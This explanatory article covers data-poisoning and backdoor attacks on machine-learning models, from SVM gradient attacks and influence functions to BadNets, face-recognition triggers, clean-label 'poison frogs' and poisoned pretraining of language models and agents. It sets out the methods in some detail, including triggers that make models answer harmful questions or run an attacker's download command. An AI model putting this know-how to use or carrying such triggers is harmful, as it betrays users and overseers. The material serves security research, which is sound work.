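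The attacker chooses a label $y_c$ for the poison, keeps it fixed, and looks for the position $x_c$ that does the most damage. Damage here means the total hinge loss on $m$ validation images, which the attacker keeps separate from the training data because the aim is to cause errors on new images:

$$\max_{x_c} \; L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k\, g(x_k)\big)$$

Here $g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b$ is the score from an SVM trained on the clean data plus the poison. The attack uses the hinge loss instead of the number of errors because the number of errors has no useful gradient.

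Moving the poison changes its similarity to each validation image, which is easy to calculate. It also changes the weights $\alpha_i$ and the bias $b$, and for these the attacker needs the conditions that hold after training. The weights must satisfy $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$, and every training point belongs to one of three groups:

- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, so $y_i\,g(x_i) = 1$. Their weights are between 0 and a constant $C$, which caps the weight of any single point.
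- Error support vectors lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Their weights equal $C$.
- Reserve points lie beyond the margin on the correct side. Their weights are 0.

Suppose the poison moves so little that no point changes group. The weights of error support vectors and reserve points then stay at $C$ and 0, and the margin support vectors must remain exactly on the margin. A badly mislabelled poison is normally an error support vector. In that case, with $S$ as the set of margin support vectors, differentiating the conditions gives

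$$\sum_{j \in S} y_j\, k(x_i, x_j)\, \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c y_c \frac{\partial k(x_i, x_c)}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} = 0 \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

$$\sum_{j \in S} y_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_c} = 0$$

For each pixel of the poison, these are ordinary linear equations, with as many equations as unknowns. The same matrix appears for every pixel, so the attacker inverts it only once. The chain rule then turns the responses into the gradient of the validation loss:

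$$\nabla L = -\sum_{k:\, y_k g(x_k) < 1} y_k \left( \sum_{j \in S} y_j\, k(x_k, x_j) \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_c} + \alpha_c y_c \frac{\partial k(x_k, x_c)}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c} \right)$$

Validation images beyond the margin have zero loss, so they don't contribute to the gradient. The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign, so following it literally would lower the loss.

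The poison's position affects these equations only through the gradient of the kernel $k(x_i, x_c)$, which is $x_i$ for a linear kernel and $2\gamma\,k(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ for an RBF kernel. The attack therefore works with any differentiable kernel, and the attacker can use it to find which pixels to change. Earlier attacks on nonlinear learners found poisons only in the space that a kernel implicitly defines, and an attacker has no practical way to turn a point in that space back into an image.

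### Why the support vectors must stay fixed

A tiny SVM shows what happens when a point changes group. Its training data are two positive points at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), one negative point at (−1, 0), and a poison at $(1, q)$ with the label "negative". With a linear kernel and $C = 1$, the trained score is

$$g(x) = x_1 - q\,x_2$$

as long as $q$ is between 0 and about 1.41. The attacker wants the SVM to misclassify a positive validation point at (1, 2), whose score is $1 - 2q$ and whose hinge loss is $2q$. The slope is 2, so the attacker moves the poison upwards. Between $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, the validation point's score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the answer becomes wrong. The clean training points keep the same scores throughout, because their second coordinate is 0.

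At $q = 1.41$ the poison reaches the margin and becomes a margin support vector. Beyond that point, the trained score is $x_1 - (2/q)\,x_2$, so moving the poison further weakens the attack. At $q = 2$ the weight on $x_2$ is −1, whereas the earlier formula gives −2.

The attacker therefore has to take small steps and recompute the solution after each one. Calculating the longest safe step is difficult, and trying out several lengths would require solving the SVM again each time. Biggio and colleagues used a small fixed step in this procedure:

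1. Copy a training image from one class and give the copy the label of the other class.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus the copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and rescale it to length 1.
4. Move the poison a fixed distance along the gradient, keeping it within the permitted range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the validation loss no longer rises noticeably.

To save time, step 2 updates the previous solution with an incremental training algorithm. The attack also depends on the starting image. If the SVM already places the copy well inside the region for its new label, the copy may become a reserve point. Its weight $\alpha_c$ is then 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the attack stops.

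### One poison among a hundred digits

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on two-dimensional artificial data, where they could check it by brute force. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. They then trained a separate SVM for each possible position of the poison in a square around the data and measured the damage at each one. With an RBF kernel, gradient ascent found a good local maximum of the hinge loss, where the SVM also made the most errors. With a linear kernel, the loss kept rising as the poison moved away, so the attack ended at a corner of the permitted area.

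The main test used MNIST digits and three classifiers with a linear kernel and $C = 1$, which distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each had 100 training images, and the attacker had 500 validation images. In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting error already included the effect of the mislabelled copy, so the increase came from the gradient steps. As the attack progressed, the copied digits began to resemble the class of their false label. The bottom of the 7 straightened like a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise like a 0.

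Adding more poisoned points raised the error steadily, although the researchers optimised them one at a time, which may not give the best combination. The results varied widely between random samples of digits, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets.

The attack also assumes that the attacker knows all the training data. The paper calls this generally unrealistic and suggests that a real attacker could collect similar data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) still left that case to future work and described the attack as a worst-case test. The attacker must control the labels as well. If people label the images, the attack works only if someone accepts a blurred 7 as a 1.

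The small training set makes the results look stronger than they would be in practice. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the attack on 1s and 7s with training sets of different sizes. It became less effective as the training set grew, which dilution can't explain because the share of poisons stayed at 3%. A more likely reason is that 100 images barely constrain a classifier with 784 weights. In many directions, like the second coordinate in the four-point example, the clean images hardly vary, so they do little to stop a poison from tilting the boundary there. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found that their own poisons exploited directions of low variance, and expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

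### The two-level problem

The SVM attack is one case of a general problem. If $D$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the set of poisons and $V$ the validation set, the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{D_p} \; L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(D \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

Poisoning is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the inner problem is ordinary training and the outer problem is choosing the poisons. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the same formulation covers backdoors and attacks on particular images if the attacker changes the outer objective.

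When the training loss is smooth and curves upwards in every direction around $\theta^*$, implicit differentiation gives the gradient for a poison $x_c$:

$$\nabla_{x_c} L(V, \theta^*) = -\,(\nabla_{x_c} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}})\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(V, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. The larger it is, the less a change to one training point moves the weights. For the nearest-mean classifier, the training loss is half the sum of squared deviations, $H$ is 4 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives 1/4 for the response of the average, as before.

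The formula is hard to apply to neural networks for two reasons. The matrix $H$ has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a network with 450,000 weights it has about 200 billion entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The formula also assumes that training has reached an exact minimum, but engineers usually stop earlier. In 2017 two groups proposed ways around these problems.

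### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models. Koh and Liang used it to estimate what happens when an attacker changes the pixels of a training image $z$ by $\delta$. With $n$ training images, the loss on a test image changes by about

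$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \big[\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^*)\big]\, \delta$$

where $H$ is now the average over the training images. Koh and Liang never build this matrix. They approximate $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient. They describe the resulting attack as mathematically equivalent to the one on SVMs.

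They tested it on a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. The classifier used the Inception v3 network, but training adjusted only the top layer. For each of the 591 test images that the classifier got right, they tried to make it fail by altering a training image. They adjusted every pixel of the training image according to the sign of its estimated influence, retrained the top layer, and repeated this 100 times. For 57% of the test images, altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to cause a mistake. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

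The altered images kept their correct labels and looked unchanged, unlike the poisoned digits of 2012. The fixed layers of the network magnified tiny changes in the pixels. An altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the whole of the corresponding distance when measured in the network's final features.

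But the changes were so small that the original and altered versions round to the same 8-bit image, so saving a poisoned image as an ordinary image file would erase the changes. Training also adjusted only the top layer, which made the inner problem logistic regression, for which the influence formula is well founded. The test did not show that the method could poison a deep network whose layers all train together.

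Later work found that the estimates often fail on such networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimated influence with the real effect of retraining. On a small network that classified flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 when training included weight decay and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening a network's layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also made the estimates worse. On ImageNet, even the measured effects of removing a training image were noisy, so it was hard to tell how accurate an estimate was. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the tests researchers use to check the estimates.

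Defenders can use the same estimates to look for poisons. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for a model that summarises text. It computes the influence of each training example on 1,000 clean documents, treats the most influential examples as suspects, and passes them to a second filter that examines their meaning.

### Running training backwards

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, including Biggio, dropped the requirement that training reach a minimum. They treated training as a fixed number $T$ of gradient descent steps and applied the chain rule to those steps.

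For example, gradient descent can find the nearest-mean classifier's negative average, $m$, from a starting value of 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step replaces $m$ with $0.6m + 0.1(x - 6)$. The slope of $m$ with respect to the poison's position, $x$, is 0.1 after one step, 0.16 after two, 0.23 after five and 0.248 after ten, so it approaches the exact value of 0.25 long before training is complete.

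For a network, the chain rule requires the weights at every step, and storing them all takes too much memory. Back-gradient optimisation reconstructs them instead, starting from the final weights $\theta_T$. It keeps two running gradients of the validation loss, $d\theta$ for the weights and $dx$ for the poison. At each step backwards it computes

$$dx \leftarrow dx - \eta\, d\theta\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}, \quad d\theta \leftarrow d\theta - \eta\, d\theta\, \nabla^2_\theta L_{\text{train}}, \quad \theta_{t-1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t)$$

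The last formula adds back the gradient at the new weights, but training subtracted the gradient at the old ones. With the poison at 10, the first step of the nearest-mean example moves $m$ from 0 to 0.4, and the reversal returns it to 0.16 instead of 0. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that plain gradient descent with a fixed step can be reversed exactly, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even simple stochastic gradient descent cannot.

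The attack worked on small models. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained spam and malware detectors on 100 examples each and added up to 20 poisons. On spam, controlling 15% of the training data raised the error to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and 25% for a neural network with ten hidden units. They also attacked a linear classifier of all ten MNIST digits, trained on 1,000 images. Poisons making up less than 6% of the training data almost doubled its error. In another test, meant to get 8s classified as 3s, less than 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

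Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. The attack had no significant effect on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, while the same number of poisons raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Poisons made for the linear classifier also had no effect on the convolutional network. The researchers concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, at least to such a small share of poisons.

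Lu and colleagues later ran the attack on the full MNIST dataset with 3% poisons. They compared it with their own method, which trains a separate network to turn ordinary images into poisons all at once. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points and the time needed to make the poisons.

| Model | Accuracy without poisons | Loss from back-gradient attack | Time | Loss from Lu's attack | Time |
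|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 | 27 hours | 2.79 | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.37 | 239 hours | 1.50 | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 | 2,153 hours | 1.11 | 75 hours |

The back-gradient attack thus took about three months of computation to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. *Witches' Brew* (2020) called direct optimisation intractable for deep networks because it requires backpropagation through all of training. *MetaPoison* (2020) backpropagated through only a few training steps, which was enough to make networks trained from scratch misclassify particular images, but not to lower their overall accuracy.

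### Exact gradients through a whole training run

Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2025 that backpropagation through a whole training run is practical. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves the network's state at a few points during training. When it needs a state in between, it repeats training from the nearest earlier save. REPLAY fixes every random choice, so each repetition gives the same result. For 1,024 training steps, it can store roughly 20 states instead of all 1,024 by doing 11 runs of training.

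For ordinary training procedures, even exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless, because the result of training changes too abruptly as the data change. The researchers therefore made training smoother, for example by replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each region, with averaging. They also scaled down the network's output.

They then optimised the pixels and labels of 1,000 poisoned images, 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 training set of 40,000. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point when they kept its pixel values within the range of a real image. After each change to the poisons, they retrained the network from new random weights with the data in a new order, so the attack did not depend on a single training run.

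An attacker normally cannot make the victim's training smoother. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same poisons into the training set of an ordinary network, its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. But their attacker knew all the clean training data, as in the 2012 attack, and the network was small and trained for only 12 passes through the data.

Researchers now use the same kind of calculation to trace the effects of training data on language models. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect these models, says that influence functions require too much computation at that scale. It cites MAGIC, a 2025 method by Ilyas and Engstrom that backpropagates through the full training process to estimate what would change if a document were missing from the training data.

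## Backdoors and correctly labelled poisons in neural networks

Most of the gradient-based poisoning attacks of 2012 to 2017 raised a classifier's overall error, which a user can detect by testing the classifier on validation images before using it. In 2017, researchers began to plant failures that such a test misses. A network with a backdoor classifies ordinary images correctly and fails only when an image contains the attacker's trigger. A related attack from 2018 uses correctly labelled poisons to make a network misclassify one particular image. Neither attack changes average accuracy on validation images much.

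### How training creates a trigger

An attacker can put a backdoor in the two-pixel cat classifier if its pictures gain a third pixel, in a corner that is black in every clean picture. The score is now $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + w_3x_3$. A weight's slope is proportional to its pixel, so clean pictures, in which the third pixel is 0, don't change $w_3$. The attacker adds copies of cat pictures in which the third pixel is white and the label is "dog". These copies push all three weights down, but the correctly labelled cats push the first two back up, so $w_3$ falls the most. Suppose $w_3$ ends at −3 and the other two weights end where they began. The cat (0.7, 0.3, 0) still scores 0.5, but the same cat with a white corner scores −2.5, which means "dog" with probability 0.92. No validation picture has a white corner, so testing cannot reveal the backdoor.

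Had the attacker not interfered with training, $w_3$ would have stayed near 0 and a white corner would have no effect. An adversarial patch has to exploit the weights that normal training produced, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the trigger first, and training then fits the weights to it. The trigger can therefore be a small, ordinary mark, but it works only on a model whose training the attacker influenced.

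In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) drew this contrast with the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt's group. They also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise a property of some inputs and treat those inputs differently.

### Two ways to deliver a backdoored network

Training a large network takes so much computation that many users leave part of the work to someone else. Gu and colleagues described two situations in which the party doing that work is the attacker.

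In the first, the user sends a network design and a training set to a cloud service, which returns the trained weights. The user tests them on private validation images and accepts the network if its accuracy reaches some level $a^*$. The attacker may add training data, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand, but cannot change the design and never sees the validation images. The returned network has to satisfy two conditions:

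$$\text{accuracy on validation images} \ge a^* \quad \text{and} \quad F(x) = l(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ with the trigger}$$

where $F$ is the network's answer and $l(x)$ is the label the attacker wants.

In the second situation, the user downloads a network from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task, which is called transfer learning. The attacker does not control the retraining, so the backdoor must survive it.

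An attacker who could change the design would simply add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Since the user fixes the design, one network has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found suitable weights by poisoning the training set:

1. Pick a random share of the training images.
2. Make a copy of each and stamp the trigger on it.
3. Label each copy with the class that the attacker wants for triggered images.
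4. Add the copies to the original training set and train the network.

They first tried this on MNIST, with a convolutional network that was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, an area they had checked was dark in all the clean images. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to turn one digit into another. With the one-pixel trigger, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the network trained only on clean data, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label.

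In a harder version, the "all-to-all" attack, the trigger made the network output the next digit up, so the network had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of the network trained without poisoned data. Some filters in the backdoored network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

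The attack worked even when stamped images made up 10% of the training set. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the learning rate or batch size to get training to converge. This requires control over the training process, which a dishonest cloud service has but someone who only contributes data does not.

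### A Post-it note on a stop sign

The next test used the detector Faster R-CNN and 8,612 images of US road signs, classed as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about as large on the sign as a Post-it note would be. Each backdoored network was meant to classify a stop sign with its trigger as a speed-limit sign.

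| Trigger | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

The bomb trigger lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points. The paper's introduction gives the loss as less than 1%, which is true only of the yellow square and the flower. All three networks also became 3.6 to 12 points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, so a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

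Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used a single photograph, but the note needed no special printing or optimised pattern.

Another network learned to give a random wrong answer whenever a sign had the yellow square on it, and it classified only 1.3% of these signs correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of signs with the same squares correctly, so covering part of the sign explains little of the failure.

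### A backdoor that survives retraining

For the transfer test, Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the US network and adapts it to Swedish road signs. They kept the convolutional layers, replaced the last three layers and trained the new ones from scratch on clean Swedish images.

In the US network, they had found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons still responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. To strengthen the attack, they multiplied the input weights of these neurons in the US network by a constant and repeated the retraining.

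| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without amplification, the backdoor lowered accuracy on triggered signs by 8.6 points compared with a network without the backdoor. The 25-point drop in the paper's abstract comes from the version amplified 20 times. Gu and colleagues report that this version lost 3 points of accuracy on clean images, but the loss is 4.4 points compared with the network without the backdoor. Still, the user had retrained on clean data and would have had no obvious reason to connect the lower accuracy with an attack.

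They also looked at how people obtained pretrained networks from the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular repository with 39 models at the time. Anyone could edit its wiki to add a model or redirect a link. Each entry could list a hash, a short code computed from the file that lets users check whether it has been changed, but 22 entries had none. For one well-known model, the hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this.

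### Attackers who control a few photographs

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker than one who runs the training. This attacker, such as an employee on a data-collection team, can slip a few labelled images into the training set but doesn't know the network's design or see the rest of the data. The researchers targeted a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, with an accuracy of 97.83%.

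In the simplest attack, the trigger is one person's face. The attacker takes a photograph of that person, makes five copies with slight random noise, and labels them with someone else's name. In all ten trials, a network trained with these copies always identified the photograph and new noisy copies of it as the other person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

A more useful trigger would work for anyone. Chen and colleagues blended a pattern $k$ into photographs $x$ of many people, with a ratio $\alpha$ that sets how visible the pattern is:

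$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The attacker can use different blending ratios in training and in use. When $k$ was a pair of purple sunglasses and the blending affected only the pixels they covered, a ratio of 0.2 made them hard to see in the training images. The attacker could later show the system a face with the sunglasses at full strength. With medium or large sunglasses, 57 poisons were enough for a success rate above 90%. Thin black-framed glasses were much harder to plant, and 57 poisons with the large version had a success rate of only 7.25%. With 577 poisons, every pattern tested had a success rate of at least 90%.

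Fifty-seven poisoned images are less than 0.01% of the training set, but they are all labelled with the target's name. The dataset had about 470 images per person on average, so the poisons would make up roughly one in nine of the images with that label.

The researchers also photographed five friends from five angles, each in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. They tested the attack on one friend's photographs at a time, with the other four friends' photographs and some digitally edited ones added to the training set. With 40 poisons, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two friends. For the others, even 200 poisons did not bring the success rate to 100%. Anyone could wear these ordinary glasses, whereas Sharif's eyeglass frames had to be designed for each wearer.

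### An outlier filter that found nothing

Chen and colleagues tested a filter that uses a common way to find poisoned data, looking for images that differ from the rest. It averages all the training images pixel by pixel, measures each image's L2 distance from that average, and discards the 5% that are furthest away, or about 30,000 images in a set of 600,000. The filter removed none of the poisons in either the five-copy attack or the attack with faint glasses.

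The poisons are photographs of ordinary faces with a little noise or a faint pattern added, so there is no reason to expect them to be unusually far from the average. They are labelled with the wrong names, but the filter ignores names. Counting the images under each name did not help either, because these counts already varied widely in the clean dataset.

Another defence did slightly better. The defender starts with a face-recognition network that someone else has trained on clean data, and trains only its last layer on the suspect images. The attack that blends a faint cartoon of Hello Kitty over the whole picture then needed 1,154 poisons to succeed 92.7% of the time, whereas 230 had been enough for 95.7% when the entire network was trained on the suspect data. But the attack with five copies of one face still succeeded every time.

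*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a backdoor cannot be both easy to plant through poisoned examples and as hard to uncover as a well-encrypted message. If a network can learn the trigger from a manageable number of examples, a defender with enough labelled examples can learn it too. In practice, a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like will rarely have such examples.

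### Poison frogs

A careful person could spot the poisoned images in both kinds of backdoor attack, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" or a face with the wrong name is visibly mislabelled. The attacker also has to add the trigger to the input later. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems with poisons that look like what their labels say and make the network misclassify an unaltered image. An attacker could leave such poisons on the web and wait for someone to collect and label them.

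The attacker chooses a target image $t$ and a base image $b$ from another class, for example an aeroplane and a frog. The aim is for the network to call this one aeroplane a frog. If $f(x)$ is the list of values in the network's second-to-last layer, its features, the attacker computes the poison

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

The first term gives the poison the aeroplane's features and the second keeps it looking like the frog. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision, which is possible because small changes in the pixels can cause large changes in the features. Suppose an image has two values and its only feature is $x_1 + 10x_2$. The frog is (1, 0), with a feature of 1, and the aeroplane is (−1, 0), with a feature of −1. The poison (1, −0.2) is close to the frog, but its feature is −1, the same as the aeroplane's.

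To make the poison, the attacker alternates between a gradient step that moves the image's features towards the target's and a step that mixes a little of the base image back in. The victim labels the result "frog" and trains on it. Training adjusts the boundary so that the poison falls on the frog side, and the aeroplane, which has almost the same features, tends to end up there too.

The first test repeated Koh and Liang's experiment with dogs and fish, in which training adjusts only the last layer of Inception v3. The attacker knows the fixed layers but not the training images. For each of 1,099 test images, Shafahi and colleagues made one poison, added it to the 1,800 clean training images, and trained the last layer from scratch. The attack succeeded every time, compared with 57% of the time for Koh and Liang's method. The network's confidence in the wrong answer was typically 99.6%,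 while its accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

Shafahi and colleagues say the success rate was so high because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images. It could therefore fit every image, including a poison that lay among the images of the other class, although the boundary had to move a long way to do so, by an average of 23 degrees. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally achievable in transfer learning.

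### Why one poison was not enough

A single poisoned image fails when all the layers are trained. Shafahi and colleagues took a small version of AlexNet already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained it for ten more passes with a poisoned frog added. The early filters changed until the poison's features looked like a frog's again, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were and the boundary in the last layer hardly moved. The attack depends on a flaw in the early filters that gives the frog and the aeroplane similar features, and training on the poison corrects it.

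Two additions made the attack work. The first was a watermark, a faint copy of the target image blended into each base image at an opacity of up to 30%. This makes it harder for the network to separate the poisons from the target, because the images now have features in common. The second was to use about 50 poisons made from different base images, so that no single change to the network's filters could separate all of them from the target. In the successful attacks, the decision boundary still did not move, but the target's features moved into the wrong class along with those of the poisons.

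With 50 poisons, 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack got a chosen bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. For aeroplanes classified as frogs, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes the network had been least confident about. The attack required the collision, the watermark and the variety of base images. At 30% opacity the watermark is hard to notice in some poisons but not in all of them, and someone inspecting the whole set side by side would be more likely to spot it.

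This attack is harder to detect than one that lowers accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues point out that Reject On Negative Impact, the spam-filter defence that discards training data which cause errors, has almost nothing to measure. They also note that training on their poisons resembles adversarial training, because each poison is an image of a frog that the original network would mistake for an aeroplane. Learning to label it a frog makes the network more robust to such images, but also makes it misclassify a real aeroplane.

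The attacker still needed to know the victim's network, and that network had already been trained on clean data. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) presented poisons that also worked on networks the attacker could not inspect. The correctly labelled poisons in *MetaPoison* worked on networks trained from scratch.

### Poisoning data collected from the web

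By 2018, researchers had reported successful attacks in which poisons made up from less than 0.01% to 10% of the training data. Whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples matters most for models trained on text and images from the web, where even a tiny share can be an enormous amount.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied in 2023 how much of such a dataset an outsider could control. An attacker can buy a listed address after its owner lets it lapse, then put new content there. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), this method could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60.

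Carlini's group also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models (cited in Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*). The share of a dataset that an attacker could alter this way depends heavily on the dataset. In Dolma 3, a newer version, all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents.

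### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested directly whether the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, as is common practice. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

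The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in its input. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

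One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

The same pattern held for a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning test, a trigger made Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answer harmful questions that it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

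Souly and colleagues note that they did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining, the first stage of training, survives realistic safety training afterwards. In the German test, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also note that they studied only a narrow set of simple behaviours, and suggest that more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, might require more poisons.

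The constant number applies to backdoors but not to general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without a trigger and found that the loss of overall quality rose with the corrupted share, roughly as a power law. More clean data therefore helps against the older kind of poisoning, which aims to increase overall error.

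### Later tests of the constant number

Fine-tuning experiments since then have mostly shown that the number of poisons matters more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies with the behaviour. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 examples for a trigger that makes a model start its answer with "Sure", across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs meant to make an agent secretly use a software tool in response to a trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisons succeeded, even though 750 was 49% of the data in some runs, and success became common from about 1,000 poisons.

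*SilentCall* also found that clean data help to keep a backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisons, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When there were more poisons than clean examples, the unwanted behaviour could also appear on ordinary prompts, where a defender could catch it without knowing the trigger.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. If the model cannot learn new features, the required trigger strength grows in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$ as the poisoned share $\pi$ shrinks. If it can learn features, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong with feature learning,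 compared with 100 times as strong without it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show the clearest limit on the 2025 result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tested the kind of complex behaviour that Souly and colleagues had left open, using a trigger that was meant to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data for following instructions, safety and tool use. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the command.

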